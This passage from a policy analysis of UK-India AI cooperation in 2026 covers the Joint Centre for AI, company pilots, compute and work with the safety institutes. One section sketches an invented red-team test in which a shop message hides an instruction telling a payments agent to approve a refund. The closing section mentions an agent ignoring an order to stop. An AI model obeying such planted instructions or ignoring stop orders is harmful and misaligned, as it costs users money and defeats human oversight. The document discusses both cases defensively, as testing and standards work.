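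In Parallel Parliament's *UK-India Technology Security Initiative Debate* (2026), the minister, Narayan, says that the two countries "have already delivered several joint AI innovation projects together" through the Joint Centre for AI. This is the strongest evidence that the centre has done anything, but Narayan does not name a project, university, company or sum of money.

Narayan's claim about the centre deserves some weight because ministers are expected to correct mistakes they make in Parliament. Westminster Brief's transcript marks a correction, dated the next day, beside his passage on critical minerals, but none beside the sentence on AI. Somebody probably checked the speech and accepted the claim about the centre.

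It is still unclear which projects Narayan meant. The two from the Neemrana workshop are joint India-UK AI projects, but they began a year before the centre was announced. Britain announced the company pilots in December 2026, seven months after Narayan's statement. Narayan may have meant projects that neither government has publicised, or officials may have been counting older work under the centre's name.

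The centre's fields had also changed. In October 2025 they were health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology. In April 2026 Narayan gave healthcare, climate, energy, agriculture and finance as examples, but not engineering biology. The difference matters less because these were only examples, but a centre with a settled research programme would be unlikely to change its examples this much in six months. Narayan also gave the centre a second role, helping to bring AI safely into the TSI's other technologies, starting with telecoms.

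Aldridge suggested linking Britain's new £500 million investment in "sovereign AI" (AI capacity under national control) to the work with India. Narayan did not respond to the suggestion.

Other accounts from 2026 leave out the centre where one would expect a mention. techUK's roundtable in New Delhi that January had a whole session on the TSI and the trade agreement, including examples of AI projects from participants, but techUK's summary does not mention the centre. The Cabinet Office's press release of 3 December also omits it, although the British government called the TSI the heart of the technology partnership. This omission is more telling because the release concerns AI projects between British and Indian companies, the kind of adoption that Vision 2035 had asked the centre to promote.

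As of December 2026, neither government seems to have named a host or a director for the Joint Centre for AI, published a budget, invited researchers to apply for funding, or released anything under the centre's name. The open-source software promised in Vision 2035 is also absent from the October statement, Narayan's speech and the December press release, although open-source code is one of the easiest results for a government to show. The most charitable explanation is that officials use the centre as a label for projects that other bodies fund and run. That would explain Narayan's sentence, but it would make the centre's absence from the December press release odd, since officials could have used the label there.

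### What analysts and industry recommended

Outside groups had warned about some of these weaknesses before the prime ministers announced the centre. In May 2025, Chaudhuri and colleagues argued that the TSI "ought to be more strategic" and that the two countries should use it to develop technology together. They also passed on calls for long-term funding and recommended a forum on export licences. Two months later, techUK and the Confederation of Indian Industry published their joint report, following techUK's first delegation of member companies to India in February 2025 and four months of comments from members of both associations. Its five policy recommendations include easier export licensing and a regular dialogue between officials and outsiders (techUK, 2025). techUK's press release presented the report as a way to deepen links in innovation, trade and talent, so industry was also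 pushing towards business and away from bias testing.

The clearest success was on export licences. In Vision 2035 the governments promised regular "Strategic Export & Technology Cooperation Dialogues" to deal with licensing problems in critical and emerging technologies, which would include AI. Chaudhuri and colleagues had proposed something close to this ten weeks earlier. The industry report came out nine days before Vision 2035, probably too late to affect the text, though officials may have heard the same complaints from companies during the four months of consultation.

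The governments also went some way towards setting priorities by putting telecoms, AI and critical minerals ahead of the other technologies. They did not explain this choice, and the lack of such an explanation was a large part of Chaudhuri and colleagues' earlier criticism.

Long-term funding came through for telecoms, with four years of money for the connectivity centre, but not for AI. The dialogue between officials and outsiders does not appear in Vision 2035 or the October statement. The India-UK CEO Forum met in Mumbai in October, but it is a general business body. Three months later, companies that wanted to discuss AI under the TSI were still organising their own roundtable.

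Chaudhuri and colleagues had also heard that officials were discussing joint hackathons and closer work with AI centres around the world. Nineteen months later, a UK-India hackathon for students appeared in the same December 2026 press release that left out the Joint Centre for AI.

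## 2026: company pilots, skills, compute and AI security

In December 2026, the British government announced four AI pilots in Indian firms, the first AI projects between the two countries with named companies. Ministers and officials had discussed AI several times earlier in the year, but most of the results were in other fields.

### From the February summit to the October council

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Lammy, by then Deputy Prime Minister, and Narayan led the British delegation. They went to argue that AI could bring growth, jobs and better public services, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026). Britain's trade department had advertised for AI and data-centre companies to join them in a notice on Cyber Exchange, *India AI Impact Summit*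 (2025). Those that went included Nscale, which builds data centres for AI, and Holistic AI, which sells software for overseeing AI systems. At a reception for more than a thousand guests, the British High Commissioner, Lindy Cameron, credited the TSI with supporting "exciting new British and Indian innovations", but the UK government's *UK showcase demonstrates AI leadership and partnership with India* (2026) does not identify any of them.

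The new British projects at the summit were a hub for African languages, a compute hub in Cape Town and an observatory on responsible AI for South and Southeast Asia, all from the £58 million AI for Development programme. Only the observatory concerned India, as part of that wider region. According to the Institute of South Asian Studies (ISAS) in Singapore, India used the summit to launch AI partnerships with the United States and with Italy and Kenya. It does not seem to have launched one with Britain.

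On 4 June the foreign ministers, S. Jaishankar and Yvette Cooper, met in New Delhi to review Vision 2035. AI received little more than a mention. In a post quoted in IANS's *India, UK discuss advancing collaborations in AI, emerging technologies* (2026), Jaishankar wrote that they "spoke about new opportunities in clean energy, AI and critical minerals". Deccan Chronicle's *India, UK Unveil New Initiatives on Critical Minerals, Maritime Security* (2026) lists firmer results, including a memorandum on a maritime security centre and approval for a University of Liverpool campus in Bengaluru. Two weeks later India's High Commissioner in London discussed AI with DSIT's top official, but again no project was announced.

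The Science and Innovation Council, which reviews scientific cooperation between the two countries, was due to meet in April, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Jitendra Singh meets UK's AI and Online Safety Minister* (2026). It met on 12 October, for the eighth time according to India Education Diary's *Dr Jitendra Singh and United Kingdom (UK) Minister Jonathan Reynolds advance India-UK* (2026). Singh, India's science minister, and Reynolds, the British business and science secretary, discussed space and civil nuclear energy in some detail. Free Press Journal's *India-UK Bilateral Talks* (2026) lists AI, quantum technologies and cybersecurity among the subjects Singh raised. No decision on AI seems to have been made public, possibly because Singh brought officials from the Department of Science and Technology, while MeitY is responsible for the AI chapter.

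DSIT still had its own permanent secretary in June, but by October Reynolds's department had become the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and in December the Cabinet Office issued Narayan's announcement. The British government seems to have broken up DSIT, which had responsibility for the AI chapter under the 2024 factsheet. Neither government appears to have explained which British department now runs the Strategic Tech Dialogue with MeitY.

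### The AI Adoption Accelerator

Narayan launched the UK-India AI Adoption Accelerator on 3 December, at the start of a five-day visit to Delhi and Mumbai. The scheme pairs AI products from British companies with Indian companies willing to try them. The Cabinet Office announced four winners of a "Dragon's Den-style competition", a reference to the television programme in which entrepreneurs pitch to investors.

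| Supplier | Indian company | What they will try |
|---|---|---|
| Disseqt AI | CRED | Ways to test, monitor and govern AI agents |
| Exception | Infosys | AI agents for regulated sectors such as finance |
| Vortex IQ | HCLTech | A tool that finds money a company has earned but failed to collect |
| Network Science | HCLTech | An "enterprise brain" linking more than 100 company systems to several AI models |

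(The Cabinet Office misspelled HCLTech's name in two different ways. Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan begins India visit with new scheme to bring British AI* (2026) has it right.)

The British government has not published the number of entrants, a budget, the length of the pilots or any measure of success. Public money may be funding the trials, or officials may have done little more than make introductions. Infosys and HCLTech are sensible partners, though, because they run technology for other large companies, and a tool that works for them could spread to their clients.

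The accelerator closely resembles an industry proposal. *Securing the Future* (2025), techUK's joint paper with the Confederation of Indian Industry (CII), called for "reverse pitching" events where small British technology companies would meet large Indian ones, especially to sell AI for businesses. Before the British company entered India, the partners could agree who would be responsible for complying with Indian data rules. The paper also called for joint accelerators, pilots and hackathons. The two associations wanted Indian startups to pitch to large British companies too, but in December all four products went from British suppliers to Indian users.

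### Testing AI agents at CRED

Disseqt's trial comes closest to safety work. CRED is a financial technology company with an app for paying credit card bills. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can answer questions and also take actions, such as looking up an account, sending a message or starting a refund. Its mistakes can therefore cost money directly.

Neither company has published a plan for the trial, but University College Dublin's *Disseqt AI, HCLTech and Microsoft Unite to Guide Financial Services Institutions* (2025) describes Disseqt's main techniques as simulation, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and live monitoring. Suppose CRED had an agent for handling disputed card payments. The example and its figures are invented.

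Disseqt would first run the agent against simulated customers, some with genuine complaints and some without, and count its wrong decisions. Red-teamers would then try to trick it, for instance with a message from a shop that contained a hidden instruction to approve a refund. Once real customers were using the agent, monitoring software would log its actions and raise an alarm if, say, the share of disputes ending in a refund jumped from 20% to 35% in a week. Governance rules would, for example, require a person to approve any refund above 5,000 rupees.

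The company would need the monitoring even if the agent did perfectly in the simulations. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in 1,000 independent test conversations, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 0.3%, because an agent with that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. Over 100,000 real conversations a month, that rate would mean 300 serious mistakes. The estimate assumes that real customers behave like the simulated ones, but fraudsters will not, because they look for whatever the testers missed.

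The public evidence on Disseqt's product is mostly the company's own marketing. UCD repeats a promise of up to 80% lower costs and a 40% gain in testing productivity. Autocar Professional's *Disseqt AI Partners with Tata Technologies and Infosys for Agentic AI Solutions* cites 70% lower costs and a productivity gain of up to 80%. Neither source explains how its figures were calculated, and none of the figures measure how many dangerous faults the product finds. The trial at CRED could produce much better evidence if the companies published what their tests caught and missed. The Cabinet Office did not announce any plan to publish these results.

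Disseqt is also an odd example of British AI. In November 2025 its headquarters were in San Francisco and its business operations were in Ireland and India, though it may have set up in Britain since then. It was already working with HCLTech that November, so it needed little help to meet Indian industry.

The same kind of testing would be useful for Network Science's trial at HCLTech, because an attacker who tricked an AI system with access to more than 100 others could cause widespread damage. The Cabinet Office describes this "enterprise brain" as secure but does not explain how the two companies will check that it is.

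### Students and researchers

The second announcement of 3 December was a UK-India Youth Hackathon, which the two governments are organising with Eros Innovation, an Indian AI and media company. Teams of British and Indian students will build "practical, responsible AI tools for industry", and the winners will get cash, mentoring and internships. Applications open in early 2027. The organisers have not announced the number of places or the size of the prizes.

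techUK and CII had asked for considerably more than a hackathon. They wanted joint PhD programmes in AI, company-funded fellowships for researchers to work in both countries, and a simpler visa route for AI specialists on TSI projects. No such scheme with a published number of places seems to have followed by December 2026.

The business exchanges of 2026 were more detailed but not mainly about AI. Innovate UK offered to pay for one person from each selected telecoms company to visit India, and the subjects included AI for running networks (*Global Business Innovation Programme*, 2026). India's Department of Science and Technology planned to send a startup delegation to Britain in September and gave batteries, semiconductors and electronics as the first subjects.

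Visas are a practical obstacle to anything larger. When techUK and CII wrote in July 2025, graduates of the Indian Institutes of Technology could not use Britain's High Potential Individual visa, because its list of eligible universities was mostly American. Even their top machine learning graduates were ineligible, although someone with a third-class degree from a listed American university could qualify. The British government had promised to double the number of eligible institutions, so access may have improved since. Employers also had to pay a software engineer from India at least £52,500.

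### Is there any shared compute?

The initiative does not seem to cover compute. The factsheet, the AI item in Vision 2035, the October 2025 statement and the Cabinet Office's December 2026 release all omit it. The hub in Cape Town is for African innovators.

The industry groups techUK and CII did not ask for shared compute either. They complained of "insufficient pooling of AI research resources and talent" between the two countries, but proposed to fix this with PhDs, fellowships and visas. Chaudhuri and colleagues, who suggested in 2025 that India and the UK build AI infrastructure together, remain the main advocates of shared compute.

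ISAS (2026) reports that the Indian government is adding about 20,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, to an existing 38,000. This makes British help less urgent, though it could also have given India something to trade for time on British supercomputers. British data-centre companies may also win business in India, but that would be an ordinary commercial sale.

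The TSI's semiconductor chapter would improve access to computing only slowly and indirectly. Both countries are strong in chip design. techUK and CII estimated that India has 20% of the world's chip designers and that design makes up 67% of the British chip industry. They expected demand for power-efficient computing to make this partnership more valuable. But a university laboratory gets no computing time from a new design until someone manufactures the chips, installs them in a data centre and pays for the electricity. Export controls also slow the work. Britain's general licence for India covers few products, so companies must apply case by case to export most controlled goods there. Officials aim to decide within 60 days.

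The San Francisco Declaration deals with AI hardware more directly. India and the UK signed it on 15 November 2026 with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). It belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led technology supply chain initiative, and Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) places it in the context of competition with China.

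According to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026), the ten governments want to depend less on a few suppliers, keep sensitive technology from hostile buyers and thieves, and protect ports, power supplies and communications. They plan working groups, with proposed subjects including the AI supply chain, AI adoption, and AI security and resilience. The declaration could make chip deliveries to India and the UK more reliable, but it does not commit them to sharing computing power, and it does not depend on the TSI.

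### AI security and the two institutes

Narayan spoke to the Indian news agency ANI on 3 December at the Global Technology Summit, which Carnegie India's *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026) advertised for 2 to 4 December. The minister gave three priorities for work with India: semiconductors, AI adoption and AI security. Since 2025, the British government has used "AI security" to mean work on serious risks from advanced AI, such as misuse for cyberattacks or weapons. On adoption, Narayan could point to the new accelerator. On AI security, webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* (2026) quotes the minister as saying that Britain had "led the way", that India had "deep interests" and that "we can do a lot more together". These remarks sound more like an offer of future work than a report on work under way.

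Both countries have an institute that could do the work. India announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025, and two weeks later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. There is no public sign of an agreement or a joint test between them.

Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States suggests what an agreement with India could contain. ThePrint reported that the American and British institutes planned at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model and considered exchanging staff. They also wanted similar partnerships with other countries. In a joint exercise, the British and Indian institutes could choose a model and a set of dangerous requests, run the same tests separately and compare results. Indian testers could add requests in Indian languages, in which a model's safeguards may work less well than in English. The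 exercise would cost little, and neither country would need a new law.

Britain also helped to found an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. India had no institute at the time and was not among the ten founding members. In September 2025, however, India joined the UK in a network of health regulators run by HealthAI (2025), an agency for responsible AI in health. According to India Med Today's *India joins Health AI Global Regulatory Network*, Indian bodies will share safety protocols and monitor how AI performs in clinics, alongside the UK and other members such as Singapore. This is useful safety work, but it concerns medical uses of AI, not misuse of the most capable models.

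Different priorities may partly explain the gap. ISAS writes that India used the February summit to move the international discussion from a narrow concern with "AI safety" towards development and deployment. Britain had moved its institute's focus towards security. The two governments could still run a joint test, but neither seems to have made it a priority.

### Summit declarations and the G20

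In 2024 the two governments promised to work together more closely in the G20, GPAI and the United Nations. The AI summits, which were not on that list, offer a simple public test of whether the two countries were coordinating, because each government had to decide whether to sign a text.

| Declaration | India | UK | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
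| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| San Francisco, November 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

India and Britain took opposite sides on the declaration at the Paris summit, seven months after the TSI's launch. India co-chaired the summit with France. The British government refused to sign, saying the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

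A year later Britain did sign the New Delhi declaration. According to Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), 88 countries and organisations endorsed it, and its seven themes include access to AI resources, economic growth and trusted systems. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. With the United States and China also endorsing it, signing committed Britain to little. Britain also made the same choice as the United States all three times, so its signature is weak evidence that the TSI had brought it closer to India.

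The G20 will be a better test, because Britain holds the presidency in 2027 and has a specific proposal. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out plans for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

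Three days later Narayan told ANI that Burnham's position was in line with Indian policy. Britain wants G20 countries to agree on technical standards that enforce limits on AI, and it hopes to learn from India's 2023 G20 presidency. Narayan thought the two countries could "lead the way" on these standards. India could be a valuable partner because developing countries might trust a text more if India had helped to write it.

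The standards would need a lot of work. At the February summit, techUK and the British standards body BSI organised a panel on AI assurance, meaning ways to show that an AI system is reliable. techUK's *India AI Impact Summit panel discussion* mentions ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company can follow good management procedures and still have an agent that ignores an order to stop, so a standard for human control would also have to include tests of the AI systems. As of early December, India did not seem to have publicly backed the Manchester Compact, although it had had only a few days to respond.
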